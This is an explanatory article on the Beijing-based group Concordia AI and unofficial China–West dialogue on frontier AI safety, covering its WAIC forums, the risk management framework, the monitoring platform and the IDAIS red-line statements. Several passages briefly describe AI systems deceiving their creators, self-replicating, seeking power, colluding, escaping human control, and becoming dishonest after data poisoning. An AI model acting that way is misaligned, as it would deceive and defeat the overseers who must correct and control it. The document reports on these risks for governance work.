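# Concordia AI and unofficial dialogue between China and the West on AI safety

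## What is Concordia AI, and why does it expect unofficial dialogue to reduce AI risk?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based social enterprise, founded and run by Brian Tse, that works on AI safety and governance. It focuses mainly on the severe harms that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might cause. These include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Concordia AI advises Chinese standard-setters and companies on these risks. It also brings Chinese and foreign experts together, mainly at a yearly forum within the state-backed World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, and publishes reports in English on what Chinese researchers, companies and officials do about AI safety.

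American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, and the two governments distrust each other. Much of the contact between the two countries on AI risk therefore takes place through scientists, former officials and think tanks. Concordia AI is one of several groups that organise this unofficial contact.

### The organisation and its founder

Tse graduated from the University of Hong Kong and worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Brian Tse* (2025). He described his later work in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Chinese AI* (October 2025). He moved to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, and studied how governments had handled earlier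 technologies with both civilian and military uses. He then advised the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, and around 2019 he consulted for OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

Brian Tse's account in the interview suggests that he founded Concordia AI in about 2019 or soon after. Neither the interview nor the SCAI profile gives a founding year, a headcount or a funder. The organisation's legal form is also unclear, since "social enterprise" could describe either a company or a nonprofit. In *Brian Tse*, the Bush China Foundation calls it a startup. Concordia published under the name Concordia Consulting in 2023, and it has offices in Beijing and Singapore.

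Funding is a sensitive matter for any group of this kind in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and that funds for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. The article also reports the writer Nick Corvino's view that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". None of this shows who funds Concordia AI. Tse calls it independent, but outsiders have little besides its published work to check that against.

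In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Tse divided that work into three parts. Concordia AI sits on national standard-setting committees and advises government bodies. It helps Chinese AI developers write safety frameworks. It also convenes international dialogue and explains Asian developments to foreigners. Tse said that combining international work with a role in Chinese policy makes Concordia AI different from similar groups in the West.

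### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. American and Chinese envoys held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. In August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met in Beijing with an American side that included the Asia Society, and AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Track II talks are between private experts only. American and Chinese specialists with close government ties held a Track II meeting in Thailand while the envoys were in Geneva.

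Private experts can try out an idea and drop it, whereas an official who raises one may seem to commit a government to it. The think tank Brookings has run a long series of talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits those talks with exploring issues before the two governments had fully developed positions. An article in China-US Focus lists past exchanges in which experts clarified terminology, went through case studies and ran simulations, which it describes as especially valuable. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* proposes that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from non-state actors, while unofficial (Track II) dialogues take up emerging or novel approaches to safety.

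Private experts cannot bind anyone. Whatever they agree on has an effect only if somebody with authority adopts it.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is the series of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants. Tse has explained the parts of Concordia AI's theory in speeches, interviews and an op-ed. The sequence below, in which each step prepares for the next, is inferred from those explanations.

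1. *Correct each side's false beliefs about the other.* Tse told Cognitive Revolution that going beyond the headlines is "a first step" and that Concordia AI publishes its reports for this purpose. Its first report, as excerpted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, opened with the complaint that foreign understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety "remains limited". Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager at Concordia AI, described the target on the Carnegie Council podcast: after ChatGPT's launch, influential voices presented AI as a zero-sum contest with a China that did not care about the risks.

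2. *Build shared terms and personal ties.* Tse says that unofficial dialogues can "foster trust" and "increase mutual understanding among the participants". The part about terms is an inference from the reports, which take trouble over vocabulary. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that the Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety (preventing accidents and misuse) and AI security (protecting the systems from attack), so a reader who sees only "AI safety" in a translated document may misjudge what its authors meant.

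3. *Agree on risks, tests and red lines.* A red line is an AI capability or behaviour that developers agree must not be reached or allowed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, in remarks that Concordia AI later published, Tse spoke of "an urgent need to broker consensus" on such lines.

4. *Carry the agreements into companies, standards and official talks.* Tse expects dialogues to help participants take refined policy proposals to their own governments, and he wants cooperation to move from researchers to industry and "eventually" to Track I. He also says that Concordia AI draws on Western practice in its work inside China. That foreign participants do the same at home is an inference, and so is the last link, from adopted policy to lower risk.

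Tse cites as his model the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. He credits them with a pivotal part in reducing nuclear risk. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on past events and the literature on Track II to reach a similar but more cautious conclusion, that such meetings are "a promising way" to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

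Organisers disagree about how much trust matters. Tse puts it first among the benefits of dialogue, while Brookings reports that mutual interest rather than trust has kept its own dialogue going. If Brookings is right, the second step can succeed with participants who still distrust each other, provided both sides fear the same accident.

### The argument that China ignores safety

Tse stated the first step most publicly in 2025, in the *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* It rejects an argument that he says is widespread in American policy and technology circles, calling it "not just wrong" but "dangerous." According to this argument, China does not care about AI safety and will not slow down, so American rules would only give China the lead, and racing ahead is safer.

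In his reply, Tse disputed the premise about China. Xi Jinping had chaired a Politburo study session on AI that April and warned of unprecedented risks. The national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before generative AI products could launch and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. He also quoted Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of technology, who had compared safety to brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence.

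This is good evidence that the Chinese state regulates AI and worries about it, but weaker evidence about the gravest risks. Tse conceded to Cognitive Revolution a few months later that Chinese companies mostly direct their safety work at the 31 risk categories in existing regulations, and that the vast majority had published no results on loss of control or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He attributed this partly to the burden of complying with binding rules, which leaves companies less willing to take voluntary measures.

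The op-ed also leaves part of the American argument unanswered. Correcting the false belief removes one excuse for racing, but a government might accept that China takes safety seriously and still want to win. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that President Trump said he still intended to outpace China after the September 2026 summit, where the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents.

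### From red lines to emergency plans

At Seoul, Tse began from uncertainty. An international scientific report had just concluded that AI could develop in very good or very bad directions even in the near future, and he argued that governments should therefore take precautions before they had proof. He proposed three measures that work together:

- Countries define concrete red lines. He pointed to deception and autonomous replication, two of the five lines that scientists had endorsed at a recent meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
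- A network of testers looks continuously for early signs that a model is nearing a line. It has to cover every major hub of frontier development, China included, because a dangerous model could appear in any of them.
- Crossing a threshold triggers a response fixed in advance, such as more safety research or mandatory human oversight until developers have shown the system to be safe.

He made nearly the same proposal in the Cognitive Revolution interview seventeen months later, but the red lines now included AI that improves itself until people can no longer understand or control it. He wanted leading companies, as well as countries, to share their most relevant test results. He also emphasized that governments need to prepare plans for crises in advance. Concordia AI had recently run an international dialogue on AI-enabled cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and he said the policymakers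 there were surprised to learn that such attacks could come within a few years.

By then Concordia AI had also started to draft thresholds itself. It wrote a risk management framework for frontier developers with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-funded research institute. The framework sets red lines for outcomes that no developer should accept and yellow lines for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Tse would like such frameworks to converge into a global one, and compares the goal to aviation, where a passenger can fly from Europe to Singapore under one set of safety standards.

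In the same interview, Tse explained why he prefers agreement to deterrence. The host had asked about a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Tse objected that nuclear deterrence depends on events that everyone can see, such as a missile launch, and that no comparable event marks the approach of superintelligence. An attack on a data centre would also destroy one of the other country's most valuable assets, and could start a war. His own scheme has a similar detection problem, since somebody must be able to tell when a model is close to a red line, and he proposes the testing network to address it.

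### The reports and the newsletter

Concordia AI began the information half of its strategy before most of the dialogue took place. It published its first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, and Tse handed it to other attendees at the British AI safety summit the next month. Staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, Brookings and the Tony Blair Institute, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Such briefings have continued. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026).

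The reports cover regulation, diplomacy, company practice and expert opinion, but their most distinctive part is a count of research papers. Concordia AI collects papers on frontier model safety that have substantial contributions from Chinese authors. In the 2024 edition, it counted a research group as "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors on at least three such papers. Those positions usually go to the people who guided the work.

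Chinese researchers published about six AI safety papers a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month by early 2024. The July 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse, counts 57 for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. It identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The growth in papers is large enough that doubts about any single month's count don't change the trend. The number of groups is a less reliable guide to trends because Concordia AI has changed its standard for inclusion. Its list shrank from 13 groups to 11 between the first two editions while research was growing.

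The share of Chinese AI safety evaluations that are published looks different depending on whether one counts companies or models. In July 2026 five of ten Chinese developers published safety evaluations, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of the 857 models (3.6%) that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published by launch. The two sets of figures are compatible because a company can publish one evaluation and release dozens of models without any. Companies may also test in private.

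Between reports, Concordia AI publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The Concordia AI archive lists four regular briefs from September and October 2026, on subjects such as new export controls, the regulator's warnings about loss of control, and the prospects for official talks. The newsletter is useful to foreign readers largely because it reports what Chinese experts tell each other. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from May 2026, relays the view of Chinese authors that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States can lead the world towards a framework for preventing them.

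Concordia AI publishes findings unfavourable to China, even though its mission gives it a motive to flatter the country. Its risk monitoring platform plots 47 frontier models by capability and safety. Cognitive Revolution cites the platform as one of two independent sources that place OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of the Chinese developers on safeguards.

### What the chain assumes

The strategy depends on mistaken beliefs about China actually shaping American policy, rather than serving as a justification that politicians would replace if it were discredited. Because the reports rely heavily on Chinese official documents, those documents must reflect what the state will do. The people who attend dialogues must also be able to speak with some candour and have influence with a decision-maker.

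The case for dialogue also assumes that experts can turn a phrase in an agreement, such as "loss of control", into tests whose results both countries believe, including results for unreleased models. It then assumes that companies and governments will act on those results even when doing so slows them down relative to a rival. Signing an agreement does not ensure that they will. Companies from several countries made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

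Finally, the talks must not add to AI risk. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal capabilities that their side meant to keep secret. Concordia AI's approach assumes that experts can compare safety methods in useful detail without doing either.

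## What happens at Concordia AI's forums, and what do they produce?

Concordia AI's forum at WAIC consists of talks and panels. The 2024 recordings are public online, so the speakers presumably said only what they were willing to defend in their own countries. Closed workshops held around the same dates cover more delicate subjects.

### A state conference as a venue

WAIC is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. An organising committee hosts it, with backing from central ministries and the Shanghai government. Several bodies can share responsibility for a single session. At the 2026 Scientific Frontiers Forum, for instance, the Ministry of Science and Technology gave guidance, the organising committee hosted and Shanghai AI Lab made the arrangements, according to *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (Long and Wang, 2026).

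The conference has quickly drawn more senior Chinese leaders. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a recap of the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, spoke at the opening in 2024 and 2025, and no one as senior had attended before. Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time in July 2026, Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. He gave the keynote, which DigiChina's *Forum* linked to Beijing's wish to offer the world an alternative model of AI development.

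A forum at WAIC therefore has officials and laboratory directors close at hand, so Concordia AI doesn't have to persuade them to travel. Chinese speakers also have some political cover, since Li told the 2025 conference that humanity should always control AI. But the forum has to compete for attention. The 2026 conference drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations and 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign guest speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). It had 158 forums, according to the government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The most common subjects were AI applications and computing power, Sixth Tone reported.

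Concordia AI's forum belongs to the lower tier of this programme. The upper tier in 2025 consisted of a main forum and two plenary sessions. Another body, CnAISDA, organised the plenary on safety, which Concordia AI noted was the first session at that level to focus on the subject. In the lower tier, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before, so safety became more prominent in 2025 without taking up much more of the programme.

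| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's forum | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, 5 July | AI Safety and Governance Forum, during WAIC (26–28 July) | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, 19 July |
| Most senior Chinese leader at WAIC | Premier Li Qiang | Premier Li Qiang | President Xi Jinping |
| What Concordia AI released | Recordings and a summary of the speeches | A risk management framework (with Shanghai AI Lab) and reports on AI safety in China and Singapore | A new version of its risk monitoring platform, a database of tests and a draft report on emergency response |

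### The forum of 5 July 2024

Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the 2024 forum. According to Concordia AI's account, he cited China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and other countries had endorsed at the British summit the year before. He said Shanghai would explore testing large models and using "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. No speaker in the account came from a central Chinese ministry or the American government, and Mark Nitzberg, who ran an AI research centre at Berkeley, explained American policy.

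The two sides largely agreed on safety research, the first of the day's four themes. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, presented the findings of an international scientific report and stressed how poorly current methods reduce AI risks. Dawn Song of Berkeley described how easily attackers get around those methods. She presented techniques that steer a model by altering its internal activity, and argued for designing systems that developers can prove are safe. On the panel that followed, Song and three Chinese researchers agreed that existing techniques could not ensure that models were safe.

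They emphasised different risks and ways to detect them, but these differences among specialists didn't follow nationality. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy or improve themselves. Song wanted to detect early when agents adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, in pursuit of the goals people give them. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted to detect harmful behaviour from inside the model. Shao Jing of Shanghai AI Lab expected the risks to become most severe in particular fields, such as scientific research.

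Two Chinese speakers differed more widely over how much to spend on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed that 10% of AI research and development go to safety. Later in the day Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong, supported one third. They spoke in different sessions and did not debate the figures. Neither figure means much without a definition of safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse illegal requests, for example, makes it safer but also easier to sell, so companies could disagree about whether to count it. A company with a broad definition could reach one third more easily than a company with a strict one could reach 10%.

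#### Testing and vocabulary

The session on testing got closer to practical detail. Chris Meserole, who directed the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommended five practices to evaluators:

- Check whether a model's answers change when the question is worded differently.
- Think carefully about how much of an evaluation to publish.
- Test the whole system and not just the model inside it.
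- Test for both ordinary use and deliberate attack.
- Measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a web search.

The last of these can change the conclusion. For example, a model that explains how to make a poison looks less alarming if the same instructions are the first result on a search engine.

Meserole also called for a shared vocabulary, giving the example of "red-teaming", which usually means attacking a model to find its faults. One laboratory might use the word for an afternoon of trick questions and another for months of work by weapons specialists. Both could truthfully report that they had red-teamed their models, and a foreign reader would learn almost nothing from the claim. Meserole and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab both asked for international cooperation on testing. Qiao's laboratory was already helping to write a Chinese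 standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI, which could include a common definition.

Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, presented a safety benchmark that CAICT had developed. He argued that outside testers provide a public good because they lower the cost of safety for the whole industry. But the companies that would have to submit to the tests mostly left the discussion to academics and to Meserole's association. None of the speakers whom Concordia AI lists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or for a Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Shanghai AI Lab builds models, but it is a research institute.

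#### Two views of regulation

The disagreement over guidance for developers was at least partly national. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, criticised regulation that sorts AI uses by risk. She said China follows a strategy based on values, which separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones. She called the country a "leading follower" whose rules must help the technology grow while making clear who is legally responsible for harm. Gaël Varoquaux, a member of France's AI commission, stressed open-source development and the danger that a few companies will hold too much power.

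Zhang Linghan also expected a national AI law to become China's "calling card" abroad. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still covering experts' drafts of such a law. A foreign listener in 2024 would have learned what a well-placed scholar hoped for, but would have been wrong to expect the law soon.

In the same session, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab explained the laboratory's "45-degree law", and the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, returned to it in closing the forum. Zhou's rule is that a model's safety should advance about as fast as its capability, which would make a line at about 45 degrees on a graph of one against the other. The rule concerns results, so a laboratory could spend half its budget on safety and still not meet it. Nobody can yet say whether a model that codes twice as well has also become twice as safe, so a laboratory can claim to be on the line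 whatever its actual progress on safety.

#### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made the proposal most relevant to Concordia AI's own work. He distinguished "safety by agreement" from "safety in parallel". Under safety by agreement, national leaders settle terms and their countries carry them out, but Sheehan thought leaders might struggle to agree on terms soon. Under safety in parallel, each country improves safety at home for its own reasons, while policy and technical experts on both sides compare what works. A high-level agreement may come later and could build on this work.

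Other speakers wanted to start work on formal arrangements sooner. Robert Trager of Oxford proposed international standards, with a reporting system to encourage countries to adopt them. Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank presented a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad principles and then negotiate detailed protocols one at a time. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to create a central AI office.

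Sheehan's route lets experts begin at once, without waiting for two hostile governments to trust each other. It should work well wherever a country gains from safety regardless of what its rival does. For example, no government wants its own hospitals hacked or its own laboratories to lose control of a model. It works less well where safety slows development. If a precaution would delay a leading company by six months, sharing information with foreign experts gives that company no reason to accept the delay, though a binding agreement might.

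The two governments had met in Geneva less than two months earlier. Asked about that meeting, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, both acknowledged that the two countries may have expected different things from it, which neither government was likely to admit in public. Both also saw value in talks between experts outside official channels.

### What 2025 added

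Concordia AI hosted its second forum at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), where China's government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The conference also issued an action plan with 13 proposals, including mutually recognised safety tests and a system for countries to share information about threats. Concordia AI, which reported on the plan but did not write it, doubted its practical effect because it named no government body to carry it out.

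Western companies were again less visible than Western scientists. The American technology figures in the recap of the main forum were former executives: Eric Schmidt of Google, and Harry Shum and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. Schmidt proposed red lines and personnel exchanges in his conversation with Shum. Former executives can speak more freely than serving ones, but they can't commit a company to anything.

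During WAIC, Concordia AI also co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two institutes at Tsinghua and two groups at Oxford. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Privacy suits the subject because a company employee can hardly describe in public how a model might escape human control and whom the company would call first. Because the discussion was private, outsiders can't tell whether the participants agreed on anything.

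### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The clearest result of 2025 was version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released during the conference. Zhou had proposed warning lines and red lines along with his 45-degree law a year earlier, and the framework turned them into a procedure for developers of general-purpose models.

A developer begins by identifying the severe risks that a model might pose. The framework concentrates on seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical harm, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Next come the thresholds, the red and yellow lines. The developer then analyses the risks, tests the model and places it in one of three zones:

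- In the *green* zone, the developer may deploy the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
- In the *yellow* zone, it must strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model and how.
- In the *red* zone, it must suspend development, deployment or both.

The zone determines which mitigations apply, and a final part covers governance. Like Tse's proposal at Seoul, the scheme sets the response in advance. A company that defines what is too dangerous only after spending heavily on training will be tempted to treat nothing as too dangerous.

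An accompanying technical report applied the thresholds to 18 leading models. All of them fell in the green or yellow zones, below the red lines. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result can't be used to judge the much stronger models of late 2026. A 2026 follow-up tested models on 17 more complex hacking scenarios. It also found that newer reasoning models were considerably better at persuasion than their predecessors, and that contaminating 1–5% of the data could make models dishonest in other domains as well.

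The framework fits Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel. Chinese institutions wrote it for developers to use in China, and Concordia AI says it resembles the safety frameworks of companies elsewhere, so specialists can compare the two line by line. However, it is still a guideline. Shanghai AI Lab trains models itself, so it has practical knowledge of the subject and an interest in where the limits are set.

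### The 2026 forum

Two days after Xi's speech, more than 20 experts and policymakers met for the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the forum's title reflected a shift in concern that Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) described as moving from what a model says to what it does. In the same article, Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University explained that agents are harder to make safe because they combine a model with data, tools, permissions and business processes. A fault in any one of these can set off a chain of others, so engineers can no longer just find and patch a single flaw.

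Wang and Gao (2026) report in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* that the programme covered risk monitoring, loss of control by agents and the emergency response to it, and risk management in different countries. They also report that staff from UN bodies and from leading AI companies in China and abroad took part. If the companies sent people with any authority, their presence would be the biggest improvement on 2024.

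Some of the guests had come before. Bengio, Zhou and Xue spoke at the 2024 forum and appear again in the summary Concordia AI published in August 2026. The summary also includes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Repeat attendance is weak evidence that the forum builds lasting relationships, since these people also meet at many other conferences.

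According to that summary, the speakers discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. The subject had become more prominent over two years. Yang raised it on a panel in 2024. At the main forum in 2025, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI was one of several groups pressing the issue, so it can't take sole credit for this.

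They also discussed open weights, which means publishing a model's internal parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Long and Wang recorded a discussion of the same question at the Scientific Frontiers Forum two days earlier. The independent researcher Jeff Wu leaned towards openness because he disliked the idea of powerful systems whose workings outsiders couldn't examine, but he accepted that some knowledge is too dangerous to spread. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge argued that the real question is how to release models. He suggested that developers remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, and that cloud providers check the identity of people who want high-risk capabilities. Removing the data works wherever the model runs, unless someone later trains it on the missing material, but identity checks by cloud providers don't stop a user who downloads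 the weights and has enough hardware to run them.

Wang and Gao counted five releases at the forum, including the new version of the monitoring platform, a database of more than 200 tests for AI risks, and a draft report on emergency response that Concordia AI and its partners opened to comment from outsiders. Like the 2025 workshop, the draft deals with what to do after a frontier model has caused trouble.

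### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Developers choose their own safety tests, which makes it hard to compare companies or see trends. Concordia AI built its monitoring platform to provide regular measurements from outside the companies. The platform plots models by capability and safety, and tracks a Risk Index for each area of harm. Both capability and safety matter because a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with mediocre safeguards.

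The platform's first report covered 15 developers and four areas. Over the preceding year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Because this measure records the highest index so far, it can't fall, and a single badly protected model is enough to raise it. The figures for each model family are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low throughout, while the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined.

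Concordia AI presented evidence of this kind in Singapore on 22 January 2026, at an event supported by the country's media and technology regulator, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*. By May, its quarterly report showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. This difference makes commercial sense, because users and regulators notice when a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, while a tendency to escape control may stay hidden until a model has the chance to act on it.

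Version 2.0, which Concordia AI launched at the July forum, added harmful manipulation as a fifth area and covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Economic Information Daily. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had found a rise of only 17–50%. Models became much more capable between the two reports, but the new version may also have used different tests and a different scale. The rise therefore reflects growing danger only to the extent that Concordia AI scored the old and new models the same way.

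## How does Concordia AI relate to the International Dialogues on AI Safety and other channels?

Two of the red lines in Tse's Seoul speech came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. Concordia AI reported on the second meeting in its newsletter, and Tse signed the statement from the fourth, but Concordia AI does not run IDAIS.

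### How IDAIS works

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the meeting with FAR.AI, a safety research group, and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has convened every later meeting with partner institutes. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, SAIF began as a project under FAR.AI and started to separate from it in the second half of 2024. SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but does not show who funds SAIF.

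Most IDAIS participants are scientists or governance scholars. Some are former officials, such as Fu Ying, who was China's vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, who was president of Ireland. A serving official occasionally signs a statement too, as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator did in Venice. IDAIS is therefore mainly a Track II dialogue, though it is sometimes closer to Track 1.5.

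In Beijing and Venice, participants spent the first day discussing technical research, regulation and international arrangements. They turned these discussions into a consensus statement, which records what the signatories agree on and doesn't bind any government or company. The next day they presented it to policymakers. In Beijing and Shanghai they met senior Chinese officials and company executives. The officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but that is the organisers' impression of a private conversation. In London the participants drafted and signed their statement within three days. The public accounts don't cover who writes the first draft or what happens when a participant rejects a clause.

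People who signed a statement may not have attended the meeting in person. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists him among the attendees. But Concordia AI believed that his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 was his first to China, so he presumably joined the Beijing meeting remotely.

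People also sign statements that ask for more than they would ask for on their own. The Beijing signatories called for more than a third of AI research and development money to go to safety. Later that month one of them, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, publicly supported at least 10 or 15%, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Zhang Ya-Qin, who had also signed, proposed 10% at Concordia AI's forum that July. A minister who reads the statement learns what two dozen experts were willing to sign, which may not be what any one of them would recommend.

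### Concordia AI's part in each meeting

| Meeting | Organisers | Concordia AI's recorded part |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | The four founding scientists, with FAR.AI, Heide and McGurk | No signatory |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF and the Beijing Academy of AI | No signatory; its newsletter covered the meeting |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF and the Berggruen Institute | No signatory |
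| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab | Tse took part and signed |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative | None confirmed |

The Shanghai meeting is the easiest to misattribute to Concordia AI, because it ended the day before WAIC opened, many participants stayed for the conference, and Concordia AI released a framework that month with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the meeting's hosts. Concordia AI claimed only that Tse had participated and signed. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) credits SAIF and the Oxford initiative as co-hosts of the London meeting and does not mention Concordia AI in its text.

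Concordia AI has been useful to IDAIS by explaining its Beijing statement to foreign readers. Its newsletter highlighted two signatories those readers might have overlooked, Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, because neither had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks. It added that their signatures did not commit their companies to concrete measures. It also noted that the English title refers to "red lines", while the Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus".

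### What the five statements added

The signatories of the Oxford statement warned that criminals or terrorists might misuse AI, that future systems might escape human control, and that AI might pose an existential risk. They gave governments the responsibility "to rein in reckless competition" and asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They met shortly before the British AI safety summit, so the statement also served as advice to the officials attending it.

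In Beijing the scientists moved from general danger to particular things that no AI system should do. They named five red lines:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving its creators

To enforce the lines, they proposed that governments require developers to register training runs above a certain size, and that researchers find ways to measure whether a model is close to crossing one. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab later set thresholds in their framework for most of the same dangers, including self-replication and deception, but power-seeking is not one of the framework's seven areas.

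The Venice meeting addressed the problem of trust. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay, and the scientists wanted states to cooperate on safety despite their rivalry. They proposed agreements and institutions for emergencies, and frameworks requiring developers to give assurances that their models are safe. They also asked for research into ways to verify safety claims by companies and governments. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) lists independent audits among the measures. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the result the most substantive consensus of the series, but the magazine belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.

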